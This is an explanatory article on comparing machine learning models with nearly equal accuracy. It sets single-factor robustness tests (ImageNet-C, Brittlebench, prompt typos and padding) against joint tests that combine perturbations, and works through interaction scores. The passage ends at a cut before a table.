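# Testing the robustness of models with similar accuracy: one factor at a time or several together

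## What makes two models near-equal, and what do the two kinds of test suite vary?

A machine learning model is robust to the extent that it keeps giving correct answers when its inputs or test conditions change in ways that should not matter, such as a blurred photograph, a typing error in a question, or a different order of multiple-choice options. Developers usually compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers, under one set of conditions. When two models score almost the same on the benchmark, their behaviour under other conditions may be a reason to prefer one of them. Testers can examine that behaviour by changing one condition at a time or several together.

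*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) describes a typical choice between near-equal models. A developer wants to run a smaller form of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, and can compress it with either of two common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which store its weights as 4-bit numbers. On 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, the GPTQ version gets 74.28% right and the AWQ version 73.70%. The two versions differ in correctness on 17.66% of the problems, with only the GPTQ version right on 9.12% and only the AWQ version right on 8.54%. The difference between those two figures is the accuracy gap of 0.58 points, which a developer might reasonably call a tie before choosing on speed. Which version scores higher also changes with the sample of text used to calibrate the compression.

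### Three meanings of "equal"

Two models can have the same total score, which means they answer the same share of items correctly. They can also agree item by item, which means they get the same items right. A stricter version of this requires them to give the same answer to every item, even when that answer is wrong. Or they can be equivalent within a margin, which means a statistical test has shown that their true difference in accuracy is smaller than an amount fixed beforehand.

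Two models with the same accuracy can make errors on different items. Suppose each errs on 100 of 1,000 items, and both err on *s* of them. Each model then errs alone on 100 − *s* items, so they differ in correctness on 200 − 2*s*. Two models with 90% accuracy can therefore differ in correctness on anywhere from 0% of the test, if all their errors coincide, to 20%, if none do. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about 10 (10% of 100) and differ on about 18% of the test.

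Two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a shared-error rate *f* disagree at a rate of *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*f*. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the classical limits on *f*, known as Fréchet bounds. The shared-error rate cannot exceed the smaller error rate, and it can be zero whenever the two error rates add up to less than one. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a matching cap for binary classifiers. A rival model can disagree with the best one at a rate of at most twice the best model's error rate, plus whatever loss of accuracy the tester tolerates in the rival. In their example, which reaches this cap, four classifiers each misjudge a different 25 of 100 points, so any two of them disagree on 50.

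The two compressed versions of Qwen have error rates of 25.72% and 26.30%, so the formula allows any disagreement from 0.58% to 52.02%. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree about 38% of the time. The observed disagreement is 17.66%, which is well below that, as one would expect of two copies of one model, but still about thirty times the gap between their error rates.

A compressed model can match its original's accuracy while getting different items right. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on a single task. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the compressed model was right on a different set of items. The median disagreement across the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 items, 17.17% of answers went from right to wrong and another 17.17% from wrong to right. An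 exact tie is more likely with so few items, and Singh does not treat the case as typical. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) had earlier named these changes "flips".

Models with separate origins also disagree. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pairs of language models scoring above 60% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. This count differs slightly from the one in the derivation above because it includes questions that both models get wrong in different ways. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for more than 17% of the people.

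Which items each model fails on matters for robustness, even if it doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the number of correct answers on this test under these conditions. Models that fail on different items may well be responding to different things in the input, but disagreement on clean items does not by itself show that they would respond differently to blur or typos.

Equivalence within a margin means that two models' accuracies differ by less than a set amount, and here too the models can disagree on many single items. Researchers often take the lack of a statistically significant difference as a sign that no difference exists. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out to correct this mistake by requiring the tester to name the smallest difference that would matter and then show that the true one is smaller. Singh calculates that showing this for the two Qwen versions,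 with a margin of two points either way, would take about 2,730 problems; the experiment had 1,000. None of 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original stated a margin in advance.

Choosing between models calls for a weaker notion than equivalence. Two models are near-equal when their clean accuracies (the shares of items they get right under ordinary conditions) differ by no more than a margin, stated in advance, that is too small to decide between them. With a margin of one point, the two Qwen versions are near-equal, although nobody has shown them to be equivalent.

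### Factors, severity and drop

A factor is a property of the input or test setup that the tester varies, such as blur, typos or the order of answer options. A perturbation is a change to that property meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. Severity is the strength of the perturbation, usually given as a numbered level, where 0 means "not applied". A configuration is a choice of level for every factor. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing image and language classifiers, represents a configuration as a list. For example, (2, 4, 2) means contrast at level 2, scale at level 4 and blur at level 2. The baseline is (0, 0, 0), and accuracy on it is called clean accuracy.

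Some factors, such as the order of the answer options, have settings that can't be ranked by strength. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) varies this order, the prompt format and the scoring method, which either reads the model's answer from its generated text or takes the option to which the model assigns the highest likelihood. In such cases, the tester chooses one combination of settings as the baseline.

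The drop is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy under a given configuration. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports drops for two near-equal models. On IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether the model followed each instruction, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.567 and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.560. Rewriting the prompts in simulated second-language English lowered Qwen's score by 0.065 and LLaMA's by 0.058. Heavy typos lowered the scores by 0.133 and 0.183 respectively. The gap between the models grew from 0.007 on clean prompts to 0.057 on prompts with heavy typos.

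Whether that second gap measures robustness depends on how the prompts are changed. If a typo turns 15 apples into 51, a model that answers the new question correctly will be marked wrong, and the drop in accuracy then comes from the damaged test. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) therefore accept a perturbation only if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes no information the question needs. They checked samples of their perturbed items, mostly with a language model as the judge and with human experts for the riskier kinds of perturbation, and report that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all crucial information.

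Liu and colleagues had pairs of human raters compare altered prompts with the originals, and the results were much less reassuring. Both the meaning and the key information survived in 88.3% of prompts with light typos, 76.7% with moderate typos and 63.3% with heavy ones. These figures don't contradict the other study's, because the two used different perturbations and judges. But the heavy level is also where LLaMA fell further behind Qwen on IFEval, and some of that gap may come from prompts that no longer posed the original task. The raters saw variants of only 45 source prompts, five of them from IFEval, which is too few to estimate how much of the gap this explains.

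The check also has to cover combinations of perturbations, because a moderate blur and a moderate loss of contrast may each leave a road sign legible but together make it illegible.

### One example, two suites

A suite is a set of configurations. In a single-factor suite, each configuration changes one factor and holds the rest at their baseline. A joint suite includes configurations that change two or more factors together. In an example from Arif and colleagues, combining three factors (contrast, scale and blur) at six levels each, from 0 to 5, gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 configurations.

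| Factors changed | Number of configurations | Example (contrast, scale, blur) | In the single-factor suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | Yes |
| One | 3 × 5 = 15 | (0, 4, 0) | Yes |
| Two | 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 | (2, 4, 0) | No |
| Three | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | (2, 4, 2) | No |

The single-factor suite runs 16 of the 216 configurations, about 7%. It needs few runs, and every drop has an obvious source because only one thing has changed. A joint suite adds some or all of the other 200. One that stops at pairs of changes has 91 configurations, including the clean one and the single changes. These counts assume that changes are applied in a fixed order. Blurring an image and then rescaling it may not give the same picture as rescaling it first, and if every order counts as a separate test, the total rises from 216 to 916.

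The configurations form a cube with six points along each edge and the clean configuration at one corner. The 15 single changes lie on the three edges that meet at that corner, the 75 pairs lie on the three faces between those edges, and the 125 triples are the remaining points.

Raising the severity of one factor therefore does not make a test joint. Turning blur up from level 2 to level 5 still changes only blur. Arif and colleagues describe a lane-detection model that might cope with fog and motion blur separately but fail when both are present, and adding more fog would not reproduce that combination. Images with the same total severity can also differ in realism. Two of their driving images have a total of 10. The one with four factors at levels 1, 1, 3 and 5 still looks plausible, but the one with three factors at levels 1, 4 and 5 scores about twice as badly on a standard measure of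 image realism, and they judge it probably invalid as a test.

An average of separate single-factor results covers several factors, but it is not a joint test, because the model is never tested on an image with more than one change. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.9 with contrast at level 2, 0.8 with scale at level 4 and 0.7 with blur at level 2. The average is 0.8. If the perturbations acted independently, and the model made no errors on clean images, its accuracy on images with all three changes would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5. The tester has to run at least some combinations to find out whether the perturbations do act independently.

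### Why equal scores leave room for differences

Underspecification is one cause of such differences between near-equal models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). Those models can behave very differently on other data, even if they differ only in the random starting point of training.

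*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) illustrates the idea with photographs of birds. Most birds in a dataset appear against natural backgrounds, so a model can often label them correctly from either the bird's shape or the background. If every bird in the test set sits in a tree, a model that relies on shape and one that relies on background could agree on every image. They would disagree only on a picture of a bird in a street, which the original test set doesn't include.

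## Can tests of one factor at a time separate models with equal accuracy?

Tests of one factor at a time can often separate models with equal accuracy. Changing a single property of the input has separated image classifiers and language models that scored almost the same on clean data, sometimes by more than ten points. The change that separates two models differs from pair to pair, and some pairs stay close. There is also a serious argument that a model's accuracy already predicts most of its results on such tests.

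### A standard suite for images

The best-known single-factor suite is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built it from the validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model names the object in a photograph. They used programs to apply 15 kinds of corruption: three of noise, four of blur, four of weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each kind has five severities, so the suite contains 75 corrupted copies of the image set.

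To score a model on one corruption, a tester adds up its error rates *E* at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older classifier:

corruption error = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) ÷ (the same sum for AlexNet)

The division makes the corruptions comparable. Fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so without the division the foggy images would count more in the overall score. The average of the 15 results is the mean corruption error, or mCE. On the usual percentage scale, AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

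The mCE also counts errors that a model would make on clean images, so a more accurate model tends to score better even if corruption adds just as many errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which subtracts the clean error rate first. By that measure, robustness hardly changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNet models. The problem mostly disappears when models have nearly equal accuracy, because their scores include about the same clean error.

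Two of the classifiers tested, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, differ by less than one percentage point in error on clean images (31.0% and 30.2%), but their mean corruption errors (mCEs) are 93.5 and 84.7. ResNet-18 does better on all 15 corruptions, but the gap varies widely. The scores are 91 and 89 on zoom blur, and 107 and 80 on pixelation. Because AlexNet's score is set at 100 for each corruption, VGG-11 makes more errors than AlexNet on pixelated images, although AlexNet's clean error rate is 43.5%. Someone choosing a model for low-resolution cameras would learn more from the pixelation score than from the average.

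Each ImageNet-C image has only one named corruption, so none is both foggy and blurred. The isolation is slightly imperfect because the images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a noisy image is also slightly compressed. Adding up the errors at the five severity levels also loses some detail, since two models can have the same corruption error even if one is more accurate on mild blur and the other on heavy blur.

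### Models that differ only in their random seed

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have different architectures, so it isn't very surprising that they respond differently to corruption. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with the same architecture. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on a much bigger image collection. All 30 started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in the seed and the method of setting the initial weights for the last stage of training.

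The table gives the average accuracy in each set of models, with the standard deviation across models in brackets. The corruptions come from ImageNet-C at its highest severity.

| Test | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
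| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The ResNet-50 models' scores spread out about 22 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two of these models picked at random would differ by about 0.1 points on clean images and 2.7 points on pixelated ones. Luck on individual images can't explain the spread on pixelated images, because with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images it would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points. The spread on brightness is barely above that level, so a brightness test would do little to separate these models. The BiT models spread out most on contrast, so the factor that best separates models differs between the two sets.

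Accuracy on one of these tests did not reliably predict accuracy on another, and clean accuracy did not predict accuracy on any of the corruptions. D'Amour and colleagues report that every 95% confidence interval for these correlations included zero. With 50 models, this means no observed correlation was larger than about 0.28, although the true correlation could be as high as 0.5. The relationships are therefore weak or absent, and testing models only on pixelation reveals little about how they rank on contrast. The clearest exception involved ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing objects in unusual positions and settings. Among the BiT models, clean accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.47.

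Accuracy can also vary more between models simply because the test set is small. In the same paper, ten classifiers of eye disease, again differing only in their starting weights, varied more in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Some extra variation was expected, because the new set had only 287 images and the standard test had 3,712. A statistical test that accounted for the sample sizes still found a difference in variation (p = 0.007). The result was less clear for ten classifiers of skin conditions. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but for one of these types, random groups of the same size would often show as much variation.

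Language models trained in the same way also differ. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, and all had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences that identified one person by profession and differed only in the pronoun's gender. The correlation between the shift in each model's predictions and the share of women in the profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes about professions much more than others.

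### Different weaknesses in language models

Brittlebench is the fullest single-factor comparison for newer language models, with 15 perturbations in four groups. Word-level changes include typos, deleted common words, split or merged words and extra spaces. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrasing rewords the question. Romanou and colleagues applied these perturbations to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families.

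Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, happened to have almost the same average clean accuracy on the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 78.5% |
| Five quotation marks at each end | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Typos | 74.4% | 70.0% |
| Common words deleted | 74.1% | 72.6% |
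| Rewording with synonyms | 78.6% | 78.3% |
| Runs of extra spaces in the text | 72.2% | 77.3% |

Claude is almost 15 points ahead in the test with quotation marks, Qwen is about five points ahead with runs of spaces, and the two are tied with rewording. The quotation-mark result looks solid across benchmarks, since the 95% intervals for the largest padding drop are 0.2 to 4.8 points for Claude and 10.4 to 24.4 for Qwen.

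Averaging the results would hide most of these differences. Over all 15 perturbations, the mean drop is 1.5 points for Claude and 2.4 for Qwen. If the quotation-mark perturbation is excluded, both means are about 1.4 or 1.5 points, even though the models differ by about four points under typos and five under extra spaces, in opposite directions. A suite of single-factor tests is most useful for comparing models with nearly equal accuracy when the tester reads each result separately.

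Whether one-factor tests separate two models also depends on which factors are tested. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B had clean accuracies of 66.4% and 64.7%, which are near-equal at a margin of two points. Each of the six word-level changes lowered their accuracy by nearly the same amount, with drops that differed by at most 0.6 points, so a suite of only spelling and spacing tests would not have separated them. Adding line breaks around the prompt barely changed Llama-3.3's accuracy but lowered Llama-3.1's by 8.1 points, which widened the gap between them to about ten points.

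Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after every perturbation, and a single perturbation changed the order in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change, even a swap between two models a fraction of a point apart. Rank correlations show how large the changes were. With six models, one swap of neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, but 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks, which implies much more reshuffling. Some of the 63% may still be noise, because the researchers ran each version of a prompt only once and did not measure how often repeating the clean test would change the order.

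In another experiment, they added more and more typos or padding characters to each prompt, as a step toward what they call "compounded noise settings". Every edit in a given prompt was of the same type, so this increased the severity of one factor and didn't combine factors. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased, while extra spaces and line breaks produced irregular and often small changes. They also combined pairs of different perturbations, but only on Qwen3-8B, so that experiment doesn't compare models.

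Changes of wording can also separate models with similar accuracy. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, once with synonyms in place of some words and once with rearranged sentences. GPT-5-Nano and GPT-4.1-Nano scored 69.6% and 69.9% on the original wording. Synonyms lowered their scores by 10.2 and 7.8 points, which widened the gap between them from 0.3 to 2.7 points. Rearranged sentences lowered their scores by 2.2 and 2.0 points, which left a gap of 0.5 points.

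Some of the drop in scores from synonyms probably comes from damaged questions. In one example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A person who knows the theory could probably still guess the answer, but the question no longer tests the same thing. Such damage tends to lower every model's score, so it inflates the average drop more than it distorts the comparison between two models.

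Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested more formally whether different models are affected by different kinds of change. They ran four model families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on six sets of questions, three with fixed answers and three from surveys of political views and values. They altered the prompts in seven ways, including paraphrase, misspelling, new option labels and shuffled options, and recorded how often each model gave its most common answer to a question.

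The four model families differed in which of the seven kinds of prompt change affected them, as well as in overall steadiness. Qwen, for instance, was steadier than the other three when the options moved. If the families had differed only in overall steadiness, each would have shown the same pattern across the seven changes, at a higher or lower level. Statisticians call a departure from this an interaction between model and prompt change. The test statistic for this interaction was 617, whereas chance alone would give about 18. The experiment did not combine changes to the same prompt, so it did not test whether those changes interact with each other.

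This result supports the Claude and Qwen comparison but can't replace it. Kamal and colleagues measured consistency, but a model can be consistently wrong. They did not match the models for accuracy, and they named only the model families, not the exact versions. With so many answers, a statistic can also be very large even when the differences are modest.

Average consistency was only 0.41 when the options were shuffled, against 0.80 or more for every other kind of change, but this low figure may reflect how the researchers measured it. The paper describes converting new labels back to the original options, but it does not describe the same step for shuffled options. If the researchers compared letters instead of the content of the options, a model that kept choosing the same content would look inconsistent.

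### Attribution, cost and coverage

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) shows how informative it can be to know which change caused a drop in scores. It makes small linguistic changes, from capitalization to dialect, to the test items of several language tasks. When the task was to find the names of people, places and organizations in a sentence, changing the capitalization lowered the scores of three smaller models by between 11 and 17 points and that of GPT-4o by half a point, on a scale that gives slightly more weight to drops from high scores. The errors showed that the smaller models had been using capital letters as a sign that a word was a name. A developer who knows this can add lower-case names to the training data, or decide not to use the model for text messages.

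However, a single-factor test can show which change lowers accuracy, but someone still has to read the model's answers to find out why. On HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, Romanou and colleagues found that word-level changes cut the accuracy of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters from 37.2% to 0.9%. The outputs suggested that accuracy fell because the model copied the broken words from the prompt into its code, which then failed to run even where the logic was right.

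The other great advantage of testing one factor at a time is that it takes far fewer runs. Adding a factor with five severities adds only five configurations. ImageNet-C, which has 15 corruptions at five severities each, has 76 configurations including the clean set. Testing every combination of those corruptions, with each either absent or at one of its five severities, would take 6¹⁵ configurations, or about 470 billion. Brittlebench has 15 perturbations, each either on or off, which makes 16 configurations if they are tested one at a time, including the unperturbed one, and 32,768 if every combination is tested. A run of one open model on one benchmark took between five and 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. At ten minutes per run, testing every combination for that model and benchmark would take about seven and a half months on that processor, while the single-factor runs would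 take under three hours.

Because each factor takes little work to test, a suite can include factors that nobody expected to matter. Otmakhova and colleagues found that capitalization, which greatly reduced performance when models had to find names, had little effect when they had to spot a contradiction in a dialogue. Negation had little effect on finding names but a large one on spotting contradictions. Negation often changes the meaning of a sentence, so it is not strictly a perturbation, and human annotators had to check whether the correct answers had changed. A tester who had chosen a few familiar factors in advance could easily have missed the one that mattered for a given task.

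Each of these tests had only about 100 items. Testing six models on 17 kinds of change in each of three tasks gives 306 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 15 of them would look significant by chance even if none of the changes had any effect. A large drop on one of many small tests is therefore a reason to repeat that test with more items before using it to choose between two models.

### When two factors test the same thing

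A test suite with 15 corruptions may provide fewer than 15 separate pieces of evidence. If models that perform well under one kind of noise nearly always perform well under another, including both partly counts the same ability twice. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) proposed a way to measure this overlap in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*.

They define a model's robustness to a corruption as its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. To compare two corruptions, say blur and noise, they train three copies of the same network. One sees only clean images, one sees blur in half of its training images, and one sees noise in half of them. Let *G*(blur → noise) be the gain in robustness to noise that comes from training on blur, compared with the copy that saw only clean images. The overlapping score is then

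½ × [*G*(blur → noise) ÷ *G*(noise → noise) + *G*(noise → blur) ÷ *G*(blur → blur)]

with any negative result set to zero. Suppose training on noise raises robustness to noise from 0.5 to 0.9, and training on blur raises it to 0.7. Blur has then supplied half of the possible gain. If noise supplies a quarter of the possible gain in the other direction, the score is the average of the two, or 0.375. A corruption compared with itself scores 1, and two corruptions score 0 if training on either one does nothing for the other.

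On ImageNet-C the three kinds of noise overlapped strongly. The corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped considerably. Since noise, blur and pixelation account for eight of the 15 corruptions, the average gives extra weight to whatever ability they share. Laugros and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 trained with different robustness methods, ANT and AugMix. ANT's lead on the whole benchmark came entirely from those eight corruptions, where its average error was 60 against AugMix's 66. On the other seven, its error was higher, at 68 against 65.

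The score can also show which types of corruption a suite lacks. Two further corruptions, blanking out the edges of an image and covering a random square, overlapped with none of those in ImageNet-C. A third method, DeepAugment, gave the best results on both groups of ImageNet-C corruptions, but its error score on covered squares was 72, worse than the 63 of an ordinary ResNet-50.

Dropping overlapping factors would be a mistake when comparing near-equal models. The overlapping score measures how much training on one corruption helps with another, not whether two finished models will rank in the same order on both. Pixelation and motion blur both belong to the overlapping group, yet among the ResNet-50 models that differed only in their seeds, accuracy on one did not reliably predict accuracy on the other. A tester can use the score to weight an average or to look for gaps, but removing a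 test because of its score might remove the one that separates two candidates. Computing the score also requires training new models. The 15 corruptions took 30 small networks and two weeks on one processor, and large language models would need far more computation.

### Does robustness simply follow accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that tests like these deserve less attention than they get. They claim that a question that is truly easy for a model stays easy however it is presented. In their view, robustness is mostly a by-product of mastering a task, and researchers see so much fragility because they keep testing models on tasks the models have not yet mastered.

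The evidence covers nine open-weight models and six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging whether film reviews are positive to answering graduate-level science questions. The researchers ran 100 items from each dataset in 24 configurations and counted a model as robust on an item only if it gave the same answer in all 24. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On the film reviews, where every model's accuracy was between 95% and 97%, the models were robust on 81% to 94% of items. This is well above the 33% to 54% expected if errors had fallen at random in each configuration.

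A similar pattern appears in ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables with its own measure of robustness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 43% on one of its datasets, and their robustness scores were 56% and 57%. The researchers also looked for particular changes that did unusual harm. In an analysis of variance, the number of worked examples, the wording, the random characters and the temperature (which controls how much chance enters a model's answers) all had very small effects. The researchers concluded that different types of perturbation are largely equivalent, like different ways of adding noise. If so, a tester comparing models with nearly equal accuracy could expect similar robustness and would gain little from trying 15 perturbations.

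The 92.4% is strong evidence about tasks of different difficulty, but much weaker evidence about two models with the same accuracy on the same task. Accuracy predicts the same robustness for both, so any difference between them must come from the remaining 7.6%. If the regression used all 54 pairs of model and dataset, the published accuracies imply that two equally accurate models would typically differ by about six points in robustness. Much of that difference could be sampling error, since each robustness figure is based on only 100 items. The experiment therefore gives no strong evidence that most equally accurate models differ in robustness, but it also could not have detected modest differences.

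Some differences were too large to dismiss in this way. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger was robust on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report this pair as an exception. ToRR contains another large difference, on a different dataset from the one above. Qwen2-72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 86% and 85%, but their robustness scores were 75% and 61%.

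The claim that perturbations are interchangeable has weaker support. The analysis of variance pooled the answers of all nine models, so the effects of a change that hurt some models and helped others could cancel out. It also measured each effect as a share of the total variance in right and wrong answers, most of which comes from some questions being harder than others. The largest effect was only about 0.005, or 0.5%. But at an accuracy of 75%, an effect of that size can mean a six-point difference in accuracy between two equally common settings of a factor, which is more than enough to decide between near-equal models.

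The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B contradict the idea more directly. Quotation marks lowered Qwen's accuracy almost nine times as much as Claude's, while runs of spaces lowered Claude's more than five times as much as Qwen's. If each model had a single sensitivity to noise, each perturbation had a single strength, and the drop in accuracy were the product of the two, the more sensitive model would lose more accuracy under every perturbation, always by the same ratio. Both changes are light, much like the random characters and altered spacing that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used, so the disagreement does not arise from one study using extreme conditions.

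The 24 configurations form a small joint suite, covering every combination of two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three kinds of noise and two temperatures. Robustness in all 24 requires withstanding the changes both separately and in combination, so the robustness figure cannot show how much any one factor contributed. Consistent failure also raises the robustness score. On a ToRR dataset of financial questions, the model with the lowest accuracy, 4%, had the highest robustness score, 63%.

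Still, some comparisons largely fit this view. Kostić and colleagues tested five models with clean MMLU accuracies between 80.0% and 81.4%, among them GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Large. Substituting synonyms lowered each model's accuracy by 8.3 to 9.6 points, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6 to 2.3. All five stayed within two points of one another under either change, so neither test separated them much. However, these tests don't show what would happen if the words and the sentence order changed together.

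## How can two models tie on every single-factor test and differ when factors combine?

A single-factor score is the number of items a model gets right under one change. It doesn't show which items the model fails on, or how close it comes to failing on the rest. Two models can therefore match on every such score and still differ widely when the changes are combined.

### Three models with the same single-factor scores

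Suppose three models answer the same 100 items. Each gets 90 right when the items are clean, 80 under factor A, such as blur, and 80 under factor B, such as low contrast.

Each model gets 10 items wrong when they are clean and still gets them wrong under A, B or both. In Model 1, A and B cause errors on the same 10 additional items, so the joint score is 80. In Model 2, A causes errors on 10 additional items and B on a different 10, so the joint score is 70. Model 3 fails on the same items as Model 2 under each factor alone, but it fails on another 15 only when A and B are combined, so its joint score is 55.

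| Items | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong even when clean | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Broken by A alone and by B alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken by A alone but not by B alone | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Broken by B alone but not by A alone | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Broken only by A and B together | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Right in every configuration | 80 | 70 | 55 |

Real models could plausibly behave in any of these ways. A classifier that relies on fine texture for some images might misclassify those images under either blur or noise, as Model 1 does. Model 3's pattern could come from a backup cue. For example, a bird classifier that can use either shape or background may cope with losing one but not both.

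### Where joint failures come from

To account for the joint failures, take only the items that a model gets right when clean. An item that fails under both factors together either failed under at least one of them alone or is a new failure. Some items that failed under one factor may also recover when the tester adds the other, for instance if one change brightens a photograph that the other has darkened. These are rescued items. The joint failures are therefore the union of the single-factor failures, minus the rescued items, plus the new failures. To get the size of the union, add the two counts of failures and subtract the items that appear in both:

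joint failures = failures under A + failures under B − shared failures − rescued items + new failures

Model 1 has 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 joint failures, Model 2 has 10 + 10 = 20, and Model 3 has 10 + 10 + 15 = 35. Subtracting each from 90 gives the joint scores.

A tester who has only the totals 90, 80 and 80 cannot work out the joint score. Without rescued items or new failures, it could be anything from 70 to 80, depending on how many failures the two factors share. If rescues and new failures are possible, the range widens to 0 to 90.

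Recording which items each model gets wrong helps predict some joint scores, but not all. Model 1 fails on the same 10 items in both single-factor tests, while Model 2's two lists of failures have no items in common. From those lists, a tester could predict joint scores of 80 for Model 1 and 70 for Model 2, assuming that combining the factors neither corrects any failures nor adds new ones. But Models 2 and 3 have identical records, with the same 70 items passing all three tests and the same items failing each one. The 15 items that distinguish these two models have passed every test so far, so the tester has to run A and B together to tell the models apart.

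### The interaction score

The interaction score compares the combined drop with the sum of the separate drops. Liu and colleagues use it for their combinations of second-language English and typos. Written out in full, it is

(clean − A) + (clean − B) − (clean − joint) = clean − A − B + joint

For the three models, this gives:

- Model 1: 90 − 80 − 80 + 80 = +10 (subadditive)
- Model 2: 90 − 80 − 80 + 70 = 0 (additive)
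- Model 3: 90 − 80 − 80 + 55 = −15 (superadditive)

Putting the accounting of failures into this formula shows what the score counts. The separate failures cancel, which leaves

interaction score = shared failures + rescued items − new failures

Model 1's score of +10 comes from its 10 shared failures, and Model 3's −15 comes from its 15 new ones. A score of zero can mean that a model had neither kind of failure, as with Model 2, or that the two kinds cancelled out. A model with five shared failures and five new ones would also have a joint score of 70 and an interaction score of zero. Real models also get a few items right only after a change, and these items contribute the same kinds of terms with opposite signs. Because the score is a net total, it can't establish why a model failed. Liu and colleagues, who found both positive and negative scores, use it only as a description.

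### How the choice of scale changes the interaction

The expected joint score of 70 used in the interaction score comes from adding the two drops, on the assumption that A and B do not interact. One could instead say that each factor leaves 80/90, or about 89%, of the originally correct items correct. If B leaves the same share correct among the items that are still correct under A, the expected joint score is 80 × 80 ÷ 90 = 71.1. Arif and colleagues use a chi-squared test for independence and multiply the scores without dividing by clean accuracy. Here that would give 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, which counts the clean errors twice.

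Medical statisticians face the same choice when a trial combines two treatments. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives definitions of interaction based on differences, ratios and odds. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, which is 9 for the clean items and 4 under each factor. Multiplying the effects on the odds gives 4 × 4 ÷ 9 = 1.78, which corresponds to an accuracy of 64%. Multiplying the effects on the error rate instead gives an accuracy of 60%, because each factor doubles the error rate and two doublings take it from 10% to 40%.

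The table shows how far each model's joint score lies above or below each prediction.

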